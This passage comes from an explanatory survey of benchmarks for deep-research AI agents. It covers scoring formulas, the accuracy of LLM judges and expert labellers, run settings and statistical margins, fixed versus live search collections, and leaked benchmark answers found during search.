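- **1, unhelpful:** $c_0$ is zero, $c_1$ is below 0.3, or both are below 0.5.
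- **2, deficient:** anything else.

A single false claim rules out a 4 because it lowers the factuality of its subtask below 1. The other ratings allow errors as long as they don't affect too much of what the user needed.

GPT-5.4 with search tools had the highest average score, 2.89, just below "acceptable". Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools averaged 2.79 and Grok 3's research agent 2.48, although Grok passed every criterion on more subtasks (30 percent, compared with Claude's 26 percent). Han and colleagues attribute such reversals to differences in how important the subtasks are, since an agent can miss many minor ones and still satisfy the user. Partial credit may also contribute, because a subtask with nine true claims out of ten fails when every criterion must be met but lowers the average score only slightly.

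The formula's ratings agreed closely with those of real users, with a weighted kappa of 0.859. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. However, the users saw the subtask results before rating, which may have brought their ratings closer to the formula's.

### A consulting benchmark with several rankings

In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) combine fact checks with expert ratings and apply several rules to the same responses. The first version of their benchmark, published in May 2026, had 42 prompts. The latest has 70, and they gave each one to Claude Opus 4.6 with web search, OpenAI's o3-deep-research and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro research agent, for a total of 210 responses.

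The prompts come with client files, and many contain deliberate traps. In one, a fashion company must choose between a fixed shipping contract for $9.9 million and the spot market, where it would pay $4.95 million plus the cost of 8,100 tons of fuel. A policy file includes a placeholder fuel price of $400 a ton, but the agent is supposed to look up the current price. At $400, the spot market costs $8.19 million and looks cheaper. At $620, it costs $9.97 million, so the company should sign the contract.

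The agent must report five figures and a decision. If it uses the placeholder, it gets the shipping volume, the contract cost and the basic spot cost right, but the fuel cost, the total and the decision wrong. This answer would score 50 percent under equal weighting and zero under a tree with the decision as a critical node.

Strict rules also magnify errors in the answer key. The key lists signing the contract as the correct decision, but this is right only if fuel costs more than about $611 a ton. Asthana and colleagues put the price at around $600 to $650. An agent that found $600 would be right to choose the spot market but could still fail the most important check.

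Former consultants graded each response on about 15 pass/fail facts. They also rated it from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution precision (whether calculations and other operations are correct) and format. If $V$ is the percentage of fact checks passed and $\bar r$ is the average of the five ratings, the relaxed score is

$$\text{VRS}_0 = 0.5\,V + 0.5 \times \frac{\bar r}{3} \times 100.$$

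The strict score is the same, except that it is 0 if any rating is 0. A response with fabricated data gets a 0 for data integrity, so its strict score is 0. A response also counts as accepted if $V$ is at least 80 percent, $\bar r$ is at least 2.5 and no rating is 0.

A response that passes 90 percent of its fact checks and gets four ratings of 3, but a 0 for data integrity, has a relaxed score of 85 and a strict score of 0. If the expert gives it a 1 for data integrity instead, the strict score becomes 88 and the response is accepted. The strict score therefore depends heavily on whether an expert calls something fabricated or merely wrong. A second expert reviewed every grade, with instructions to change a 0 to a 1 if the written reason described only ordinary errors.

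The rule about zeros does not affect which responses are accepted. If one of the five ratings is 0, the average can be at most $12/5 = 2.4$, which is below the required 2.5. Asthana and colleagues found that all 57 responses with a zero also failed another condition. They keep the rule as a safeguard for future cases, but it cannot change acceptance in those either.

The table gives the results for all 70 prompts. In the strict row, expert ratings count for 60 percent of the score instead of 50, but changing the weights moved the strict scores by less than 1.5 points.

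| Measure | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed score | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Strict score | 61.7 | 52.3 | 38.8 |
| Responses accepted | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Rated 2 or 3 for data integrity | 58.6% | 62.9% | 32.9% |
| Rated 2 or 3 for execution precision | 47.1% | 51.4% | 30.0% |
| Rated 2 or 3 for relevance | 84.3% | 70.0% | 72.9% |
| Rated 2 or 3 for format | 77.1% | 62.9% | 65.7% |

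Based on these figures, a reader who needs reliable data might choose Gemini, while one who wants a focused, well-presented report might choose o3. Claude is far behind on the strict score because zeros lowered its score the most, but it ties with Gemini on acceptance, which counts only how many responses are good enough and, unlike the averages, doesn't reflect how bad the failures are.

Across the three agents, 29 of the 210 responses, or 14 percent, were good enough. Most of the others failed the fact checks, since only 59 responses passed the required 80 percent of them. Another 13 responses met that threshold and had no rating below 2, but their average rating was too low. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, and changing them changes the results. The best agent passed at least 80 percent of the fact checks on 32.9 percent of prompts, but passed every check on only 14.3 percent.

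The differences in acceptance are too small to rank the agents. o3 had 11 responses accepted, and Gemini and Claude had nine each. o3 succeeded on 10 prompts where Claude failed, and Claude succeeded on eight where o3 failed, a split that chance could easily produce ($p = 0.815$). In the version with 42 prompts, Gemini had appeared well ahead, with 21.4 percent of its responses accepted against 9.5 percent for each of the others.

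The agents also succeeded on different prompts, and no prompt had an accepted response from both Claude and Gemini. At least one of the three agents produced an acceptable response to 25 of the 70 prompts (36 percent), so a client who could pick the right agent for each prompt would get more than twice as many acceptable responses as one who always used o3.

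## Checking whether the grader is right

In most benchmarks, the pass/fail marks behind a score come from an LLM judge, a language model that reads an answer and decides whether it meets a criterion. The judge can be wrong even when the criterion is clear, and its mistakes carry through to the score. Testers can check a judge in five steps:

1. Have people mark a sample of real answers by hand.
2. Measure how often the people agree with one another, then settle their disagreements.
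3. Compare several judges with the settled labels.
4. Run each judge more than once on the same answers.
5. Test whether the judge's scores put the agents in the same order as people do.

Wang and colleagues did all five for LifeSearch. They took one report for each of 20 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, with 402 criteria in total. Two or three experts marked each report independently. The experts disagreed on 65 criteria (16 percent) and settled each disagreement by discussion.

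### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look high for a poor reason. If two people each pass 95 percent of criteria at random, they agree $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5$ percent of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person says "pass". The two random markers would score about 0, which means no more agreement than chance.

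In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two groups of people label the same 2,458 checks, each of which paired one criterion with one output from a research or coding agent. The groups agreed on 90.4 percent of the checks, and chance agreement was about 50 percent, so kappa was $(0.904-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.808$. LifeSearch's experts averaged 0.715, which is lower but still good. Labelling was easier in Peng and colleagues' study because they had removed criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions or lacked the evidence to decide them.

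### Eleven settings for one judge

Wang and colleagues then tried four models as judges in 11 settings. They varied the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, and how much it reasoned before answering. They ran each setting three times on the same reports. The table shows seven of the settings. Accuracy is the average share of verdicts that matched the experts' settled labels, and consistency is the share of criteria that got the same verdict in all three runs.

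| Judge | Reasoning | Temperature | Consistency | Accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 0 | 98.8% | 84.25% | 84.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | Default | 94.5% | 84.00% | 84.33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | Default | 94.8% | 82.42% | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | 0 | 94.8% | 81.43% | 81.34% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | Default | 95.3% | 79.35% | 79.10% |
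| GPT-5.5 | Off | 0 | 98.8% | 75.95% | 76.37% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Off | 0 | 99.0% | 75.62% | 75.62% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning was the most consistent setting but also the least accurate. Its verdicts almost never changed between runs, yet about a quarter of them were wrong. A majority vote over three runs can't fix mistakes that recur in every run, and it added at most 0.42 points in any setting. Stable scores across repeated runs are therefore weak evidence that a judge's scores are right.

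The researchers chose the setting in the first row, but it beat the second by only one criterion out of 402. With a sample this size, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of at least 3.6 points either way, and probably more, since the criteria come from only 20 reports. The evidence that reasoning helps is stronger, because turning it on raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy by nearly seven points.

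Gemini 3.1 Pro also came first at judging research reports in the test by Peng and colleagues, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails, so a judge that passes everything scores 50 percent. The human labellers averaged 94.5 percent against the final labels, even though those labels came from their own work. The cleaner criteria probably explain much of the difference from LifeSearch's 84 percent, though the two figures use different measures.

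Peng and colleagues read the judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. Some judges accepted partial evidence, such as links for only two of three laptops when all three needed one. Others added requirements, such as expecting a reason to compare the laptops on several features when one was enough. The mistakes also differed between models. On research reports, the errors made by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1 percent on average. A vote among different models might therefore correct more mistakes than repeated votes by one model, which brought little improvement after three to five votes.

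A judge that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared three judges with experts on the qualitative side of investment reports. On reports from OpenAI's agent, GPT-5 matched the experts on 75 percent of report pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 on 30 percent. LifeSearch ranked Google's model above OpenAI's, but it used newer models, and the *Deep FinResearch Bench* trial covered only eight companies. Testers need to label a sample from their own benchmark to check their judge.

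Benchmark designers also have to decide how many verdicts a grader can choose from. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 checks from 12 reports, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.893 when the verdict was pass or fail and 0.806 when it could also be "partially satisfied". For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the third option lowered the score from 0.865 to 0.630. *DRBench Pro* kept the pass/fail version, which makes the marks more reliable but gives no partial credit.

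### How judge errors change a score

The effect of errors on a score depends on how often the judge is wrong in each direction. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the judge passes a criterion that the answer meets, and $q_0$ the probability that it fails one that the answer does not meet. If the true share of criteria met is $\theta$, then the judge reports on average

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0).$$

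*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to correct scores. If a judge accepts 16 percent of wrong answers and rejects 16 percent of right ones, which is close to LifeSearch's best setting, the formula becomes $p = 0.68\,\theta + 0.16$.

| True score | Reported, 16% errors | Reported, 5% errors | Reported, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
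| 100% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| 60% | 57% | 59% | 60% |
| 40% | 43% | 41% | 40% |
| 0% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| Gap of 10 points | 6.8 | 9.0 | 9.8 |

A perfect report scores 84 percent and a worthless one 16 percent. Scores near the middle change little, but differences between agents shrink by about a third. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.4 percent on LifeSearch and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.1. If the judge were equally likely to err on met and unmet criteria, whatever their weights, the true scores would be about 70 and 59, and the lead would be 11 points instead of 7.

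The errors may not be even, however, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how they divide. Suppose that an agent truly meets 60 percent of the criteria and the judge is wrong on 16 percent of them. If every error is a wrong pass, the agent scores 76 percent, and if every error is a wrong fail, it scores 44 percent. Testers should therefore publish $q_1$ and $q_0$ separately. They can then solve the formula for the true score:

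$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$. In one example, Lee, Zeng and colleagues consider a judge with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$ that reports a score of 30 percent. Even with an unlimited number of judged answers, testers would need about 200 human labels, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, to narrow the confidence interval to less than 10 points.

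The grader's error rates may also differ between the agents being compared. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Youden's $J$ to measure this on two smaller models' answers to exam questions. $J$ equals $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ and is 0.68 in the LifeSearch example. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can then reverse their ranking, and in one of Fiedler's cases the better model came out worse with high confidence.

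Research agents could easily cause the same problem, because a judge may overlook more in a longer answer. In *Mind2Web 2*, Gemini's research agent averaged 3,357 words per answer and OpenAI's averaged 559. LifeSearch's 20 labelled reports are too few to estimate a separate error rate for each of 12 agents.

Errors that vary from one criterion to the next matter much less in an average over many tasks than in the score of a single report. For a report with 20 equally weighted criteria, a judge that is wrong 16 percent of the time adds random error with a standard deviation of about 8 points. Over LifeSearch's 4,014 criteria, the same errors add only about 0.6 points if they are independent. A judge can therefore rank agents well but still be unreliable on any one report. It is also unreliable for measuring full success, because a flawless report would pass all 20 checks only $0.84^{20}$,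 or 3 percent, of the time.

### Whether the rankings match people's

For the last step, Wang and colleagues asked people to rank complete reports from seven agents on 30 tasks (210 reports in all). The reports were anonymous and in random order, and the rankers considered accuracy, completeness and formatting.

| Rank | People's order | Order by rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol |
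| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
| 3 | Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro |
| 4 | Kimi-K3 | Kimi-K3 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Hy3 |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 7 | Hy3 | GLM-5.2 |

Rank correlation measures how similar two orders are, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite. Spearman's version uses $d$, the difference between an agent's two ranks, and Kendall's counts the pairs of agents that the two lists put in the same order ($C$) or in opposite orders ($D$). For $n$ agents without ties,

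$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Here the squared differences add up to $1+1+4 = 6$, so $\rho = 1 - 36/336 = 0.89$. Of the 21 pairs, 19 agree and two disagree, so $\tau = 17/21 = 0.81$.

This is good evidence that the rubric scores separate strong agents from weak ones, but weaker evidence that they rank close rivals correctly. The study left out four agents that scored within three points of one another on the full benchmark. Across all 203 tasks, Kimi-K3 scored higher than Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, so the match in third and fourth place depends partly on which 30 tasks the researchers used. A match is even weaker evidence when fewer agents are ranked. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) collected votes from 17 people on 176 requests and found that their order for three agents matched an LLM judge's, but two random orders of three agents would match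 one time in six.

A harder test compares reports on the same request. For DRBench Pro, three experts rated 72 reports, from six agents on 12 requests, from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. Huang and colleagues averaged the experts' ratings, correlated them with the benchmark's scores within each request, and averaged the correlations across requests. For the three criteria, the average Spearman correlations were between 0.777 and 0.833, and the average Kendall correlations were between 0.696 and 0.751.

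The same experiment shows that this kind of test checks the scoring rule as well as the judge. DRBench Pro arranges its criteria in a tree of related facts and gives extra credit for following a chain of them. When the researchers kept the judge's verdicts but scored each report by the share of criteria met, Spearman's correlation with people for overall quality fell from 0.833 to 0.597. A low correlation may therefore come from the scoring rule, even when the judge marks every criterion correctly.

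People often disagree about which report is better. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts rank reports on computer science questions in sets of three, which took 45 to 50 minutes per set. Two experts agreed on only 55.0 percent of pairs when a tie against a preference counted as a disagreement, and on 82.9 percent when it got half credit. Kendall's correlation between the benchmark and the experts was 0.40 for the order of the six systems but only 0.25 for individual reports. Agreement was higher when the systems differed more in quality, so LifeSearch's 0.81 and this 0.40 don't show that one judge is twice as good as the other.

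Part of the disagreement comes from asking people and judges different questions. An expert's preference for a well-organised report doesn't show whether its citations are sound. When Hwang and colleagues had experts and the judge check the same claims, the two agreed 69 percent of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75 percent of the time on whether a citation was relevant. Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences only to compare systems, and giving people the same instructions as the judge when testing a particular measure.

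A single expert is also a noisy standard because experts' tastes differ. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with individual experts on 68 percent of verdicts about pairs of automated research reports, while two experts agreed with each other on 58 percent. The study used only ten pairs, but the result makes sense if the judge's verdicts are closer to the experts' average than a single expert's are.

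### A separate judge program for each task

*Mind2Web 2* narrows each verdict by giving each task its own grading program. One component, the Verifier, uses OpenAI's o4-mini to answer one small question at a time, such as whether the cited page shows a given wardrobe at a given price. A model drafts each program and corrects common errors in its draft, and people then revise it in two stages.

To audit the programs, the researchers sampled 15 tasks and took two answers to each, leaving out answers that had failed completely. An evaluator who knew the tasks but had not helped write the programs repeated the same 720 checks by hand and disagreed with the Verifier on 35. A developer of the programs then reviewed these 35 cases with the evaluator, who turned out to be wrong in 27 of them.

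Of the other eight, three were verdicts that were too strict or too lenient. Four happened because the evidence was in a collapsed section of a web page, which the program could not read. In the last, two sources gave different years, and the researchers did not count it as an error. That left seven errors in 720 checks, an accuracy of 99.03 percent.

Before the review, the agreement was 95.1 percent, and a less careful study would have reported that as the judge's accuracy. The review may also have overstated the programs' accuracy. It covered only the disagreements, so it could not find checks where the program and the evaluator had made the same mistake, and one of the two people settling the disputes had worked on the programs. Still, the programs are probably much more accurate than a general judge, because most of their questions have a plain answer on a page they are given. They also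 take far more work to write. Since an average tree has 34 basic checks, a 1 percent chance of a wrong fail on each would still deny full marks to about 29 percent of flawless answers.

Mistakes in the human labels affect LifeSearch's figure too. If a judge is right 95 percent of the time, the labels are right 90 percent of the time and the judge's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors, the judge appears to be right only 86 percent of the time. LifeSearch's experts discussed their disagreements, which should have removed many labeling errors, but not those they all shared.

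### When the experts are wrong

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how often experts are right when they check a research report's claims against the wider literature. The experts were PhD students who had published in the field they would be checking. Each expert wrote six research questions, and deep-research agents wrote reports answering them. The expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

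A quarter of the claims in each batch were hidden tests with known answers. About four in five of these were real sentences that the researchers had altered to add an error, such as a reversed cause or a finding stretched beyond what the study had tested. Others were narrow, well-sourced statements. The experts knew that the batches contained tests and that full pay depended on passing them, but they were right on only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims.

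About 80 percent of the hidden test claims were false, so the experts could have scored higher by rejecting every claim, and they must have accepted many planted errors. Their 60.8 percent score doesn't measure their accuracy on an ordinary report, because false claims are less common there. Only 27 percent of the benchmark's other claims were unsupported. With hypothetical rates of catching 55 percent of errors and accepting 85 percent of sound claims, the experts would score 61 percent on the hidden tests but 77 percent on an ordinary mix. Any expert who is better at accepting true claims than at spotting false ones would also score higher on the ordinary mix.

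The result also applies more to some labels than to others. A LifeSearch expert compares a report with a criterion that already contains the verified fact, while a DeepFact expert had to find the evidence, which sometimes took hours per claim. Expert labels are therefore a reasonable standard for whether a report states a given price, but a much weaker one for whether a scientific claim is true.

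Adding more experts may not help. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that a second annotator from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement (and would have raised kappa) without making the labels more accurate. Hidden test claims avoid this problem because they compare annotators' labels with known answers instead of with each other.

The researchers had more success when experts reviewed an agent's evidence. An agent checked each claim, and where it disagreed with the current label, an expert decided which had the better reasons behind it. The first round raised accuracy on the hidden claims to 80.4 percent, and two more rounds with stronger agents raised it to 90.9 percent. On 22.4 percent of the hidden claims, a correct agent led the expert to fix a mistake, while on 2.8 percent, a wrong agent led the expert to abandon a correct answer.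 On another 11.2 percent, the agent and the expert were both wrong, and the label stayed wrong.

DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checking agent, proposed many of the revisions to the labels and then scored highest on the finished benchmark, with 87.2 percent. The hidden claims have answers that don't depend on any agent, but the other labels may partly reflect how DeepFact-Eval searches and reasons. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan to have experts check the labels again whenever revisions have changed more than 5 percent of them.

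## Running the test so that scores can be compared

Even with a perfect grader, an agent's score depends on how the testers ran it. A better search engine can more than double the number of questions a model answers correctly, and repeating the run can change the score by several points. Some correct answers may also come from a web page that reproduces the answer key.

### What to fix and report

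Chen and colleagues measured several of these effects with BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed collection of documents. They tested each model with two search engines, one at a time. BM25, a standard method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model, ranks them by similarity of meaning.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
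|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4 with BM25 and 7.5 points lower with the other engine. The first gap could be due to chance, but the second is too large for that, so testing with only one engine could give a misleading comparison of the two models.

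Scores also depend on how much of each document an agent can read. In the main experiments, the models received only the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of each document. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4 to 43.6 percent. Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model deliberates, had an even larger effect. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 13.4 percent on the low setting and 34.6 percent on the high one, where it searched about 24 times per question instead of twice. The much larger gpt-oss-120B scored 24.9 percent on the low setting, which is above the smaller model's score on low but below its score on high.

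A score that others can compare with their own needs at least these details:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date of the run, reasoning effort, temperature and prompt |
| Search engine | Name, number of results per query and length of the excerpts |
| Page reader | Software, and how much of each page reaches the model |
| Searches | Limit per question, and the average number the agent used |
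| Time | Limit per question, and the score for a run that reaches it |
| Cost | Average per question, including search fees |
| Blocked sites | Full list, and the date it took effect |
| Runs | Number per question, the rule for combining them and the spread between them |

*LiveBrowseComp* is a good model for much of this. All its agents used the same search service, with up to ten results per query, the same page reader and the same tool for running Python code. They had up to 250 steps and 256,000 tokens of context, ran at a temperature of 0.7 and attempted every question four times.

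Equal limits do not suit every purpose. Lee and colleagues limited models to ten searches on K-BrowseComp to make them comparable, but GPT-5 averaged more than 20 on BrowseComp-Plus with either search engine, so the same limit there would probably have cut many of its attempts short. A shared limit shows which model does the most with the same resources, but someone choosing a product would rather know how well each one does under its normal settings. *LiveBrowseComp* left out the methods that many commercial agents use to condense their earlier steps, which kept the comparison simple but, as the paper acknowledges, may have lowered the scores.

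How much an agent can do within a time limit also depends on how fast the search engine is. Chen, Faria and colleagues found in *DR Tulu 2* that agents in training spent 186 seconds per attempt waiting for a live search service, compared with 0.8 seconds for a local one. With a five-minute limit, an agent using the live service would spend more than half its time waiting.

### One attempt or several

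Single-run accuracy, or pass@1, is the share of questions that an agent gets right on one attempt. Some papers instead report pass@k, the share that it gets right at least once in $k$ attempts. A stricter measure, pass^k, counts only the questions that it gets right every time. If an agent attempts a question $m$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimates for that question are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},$$

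where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $m$. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions. An agent that succeeds on three of ten attempts has a pass@1 of 0.30, a pass@2 of 0.53 and a pass^2 of 0.07.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. One agent solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on a single attempt, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts and 15.5 percent on all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been about 88 percent and 0.5 percent. The agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts helped mainly on the tasks in between. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that a large gap between pass@1 and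 pass@k can be a reason to train an agent further, because the agent can already solve the tasks, but not consistently.

The choice of measure also matters for search agents. In *LiveBrowseComp*'s tests, MiniMax M2.5 with search tools averaged 60.4 percent on BrowseComp over four runs, but it answered 73.0 percent of the questions correctly at least once. Without search tools, it answered 44.5 percent correctly at least once in four tries. The fair comparison is between 44.5 and 73.0 percent, because using the 60.4 percent average would understate how much searching helped.

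Pass@1 estimates how often a user who asks a question once will get a correct answer. Pass@k is useful when someone can pick the right answer out of several, which is realistic for a song title but much less so for a 3,000-word report.

### How much of a score is chance

GPT-5.5 answered 137 of K-BrowseComp's 300 questions correctly in its only run, or 45.67 percent. A different set of 300 similar questions would have given a somewhat different score. If $p$ is the score and $n$ the number of questions, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

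$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.457 \times 0.543}{300}} \approx 0.056,$$

or about 6 points either way. The model's accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 51 percent. GPT-5.4-mini scored 30.67 percent on the same benchmark and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30.00 percent, a difference of two questions that says nothing about which is better.

For a score near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about ±13 points with 57 questions, 6.4 with 232, 3.4 with 830 and 2.8 with BrowseComp's 1,266. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

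Running the agent again removes only part of this error. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, for each agent and setting, the highest and lowest of ten single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make output repeatable, did not remove the variation. These were coding tasks; in search tasks, live results that change between runs could add to the variation.

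The two kinds of error combine as follows:

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_q + \frac{V_r}{R}\right).$$

Here $V_q$ measures how much the agent's success rate varies from question to question, $V_r$ measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same question, and $R$ is the number of runs. For the coding agent that scored 34.4 percent, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so $V_q$ and $V_r$ were about equal. If that were also true of GPT-5.5 on the Korean questions, four runs would reduce the margin from 5.6 to 4.5 points, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 4.0. To reduce it further, the testers would need more questions.

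When two agents answer the same questions, testers can compare them more precisely by looking at the questions on which only one succeeds. Suppose one agent gets 46 percent of 300 questions right and another gets 40 percent. If $b$ is the number that only the first gets right and $c$ the number that only the second does, the margin on the difference is

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

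With $b=29$ and $c=11$, the difference is 6 points with a margin of 4.1, so the first agent is probably better. With $b=59$ and $c=41$, the difference is still 6 points but the margin is 6.5, so the difference could be due to chance. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two overall scores, which is a good reason to publish the result for each question.

### The live web or a fixed collection

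A test on the live web gives an agent the same search problem its users have, including current prices, broken links and pages that contradict one another. But nobody can repeat the test exactly, because search companies change their rankings and site owners change their pages. If an agent scores higher in June than in January, either the agent or its search engine may have improved. Search fees also add up over thousands of questions.

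A fixed collection lets testers rerun an experiment cheaply and change one part at a time. When Chen and colleagues skipped the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the documents with relevant evidence, it answered 93.5 percent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, so most of its errors when it had to search came from not finding the evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* describes the opposite experiment, which removed every supporting document from the collection. On average, six models answered 6.2 percent of the questions correctly at least once in four tries, compared with 26.1 percent when they had no search tool. Unhelpful search results had apparently led them away from answers they would have given from memory. This experiment would be impossible on the live web, where testers can't remove all the evidence.

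In exchange, testers give up current information and most of the web's misleading pages. To see whether size mattered, Chen and colleagues expanded their collection to 9.8 million documents, nearly 100 times the original number. The embedding model still beat BM25, and they concluded that the small collection was adequate for comparing agents and search engines. But they tested only two weak agents on the larger collection, and one agent's accuracy with the embedding model fell by nearly a third, from 10.4 to 7.1 percent.

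Yang and colleagues went further in that direction with the 25.6 million documents of BrowseComp-Wikipedia, but they kept only the 232 questions that could be answered from English Wikipedia alone. By their main measure, a system succeeds if it retrieves a page with the necessary evidence, whether or not it then gives the right answer. Their own system found such a page within its first 100 results for 36.1 percent of the questions, a figure that is not comparable with accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus.

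Even the name of a fixed collection may not identify it. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also reports results on BrowseComp-Wikipedia, which has the same number of questions but about 6 million articles. Another of its tests gave agents a collection of 553 million documents, much closer to the scale of the web, but had only 57 questions, so the scores have a margin of error of up to 13 points.

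*DR Tulu 2* offers some evidence that skills learned on a fixed collection carry over to the live web. Chen, Faria and colleagues trained one version of an agent with live search and another with local search, then tested both on the live web. Accuracy rose from 27.5 percent before training to 35.4 percent with live search and 38.2 percent with local search. Search fees during training were $4,548 for the live version and $17.52 for the local one. An earlier study had found that agents trained locally did worse. The difference may be due to how Chen, Faria and colleagues built their collection. They predicted what an agent would search for and downloaded the matching web pages in advance, which worked better than using Wikipedia for the same training questions.

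This evidence is about training, however, so it doesn't show that the agent with the best score on a fixed collection will also be best on the live web. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) checked this more directly in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*. They tested their agents on a simulated search service and report that the results were consistent with live search. For now, it is better to compare models or search methods on fixed collections and finished products on the live web.

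### When the answers are online

Benchmark answers reach the web when researchers print sample questions in papers, upload datasets to code repositories or publish logs of their agents' runs. A model can then learn the answers in training, or an agent can find them while searching during the test.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for the second kind of contamination in six sets of medical and science questions. They examined every step of the trajectories of Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, for three things:

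- **Benchmark addresses.** The search results include a site that hosts benchmark data or exam questions. The researchers detected these by matching web addresses against a list of patterns.
- **The question's text.** A page contains the question, or the passage behind it, but not the answer. They measured the longest stretch of text that the page and the question had in common.
- **The answer.** A page contains both the question and its answer, according to an LLM judge.

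On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent opened a page containing the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 95 percent of those right. Leaving them out would lower its score from about 87 to 85 percent, assuming they were no easier or harder than the rest. Visiting a benchmark site gave no consistent advantage when the page didn't contain the answer, so counting visits to benchmark sites would be a poor measure of inflated scores.

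The researchers say that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4 percent, but their evidence for that figure is weak. The agent scored 24.8 percent on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 20.8 percent on the 77 of them that involved no benchmark addresses. The researchers' figure matches that gap. But the agent found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points, and a score based on 77 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points.

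Finding an answer online does not always raise the score much. Google's Gemini research agent opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing exams. It scored 99 percent with web search and 97 percent without it. Leaked answers are more likely to inflate scores on questions that the model cannot already answer.

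Testers have four main defences, each with a weakness.

A **private test set** keeps the questions off the web, but outsiders then cannot check the answer key. This matters because many published keys contain errors. Running the test on a company's hosted model also sends the questions to that company.

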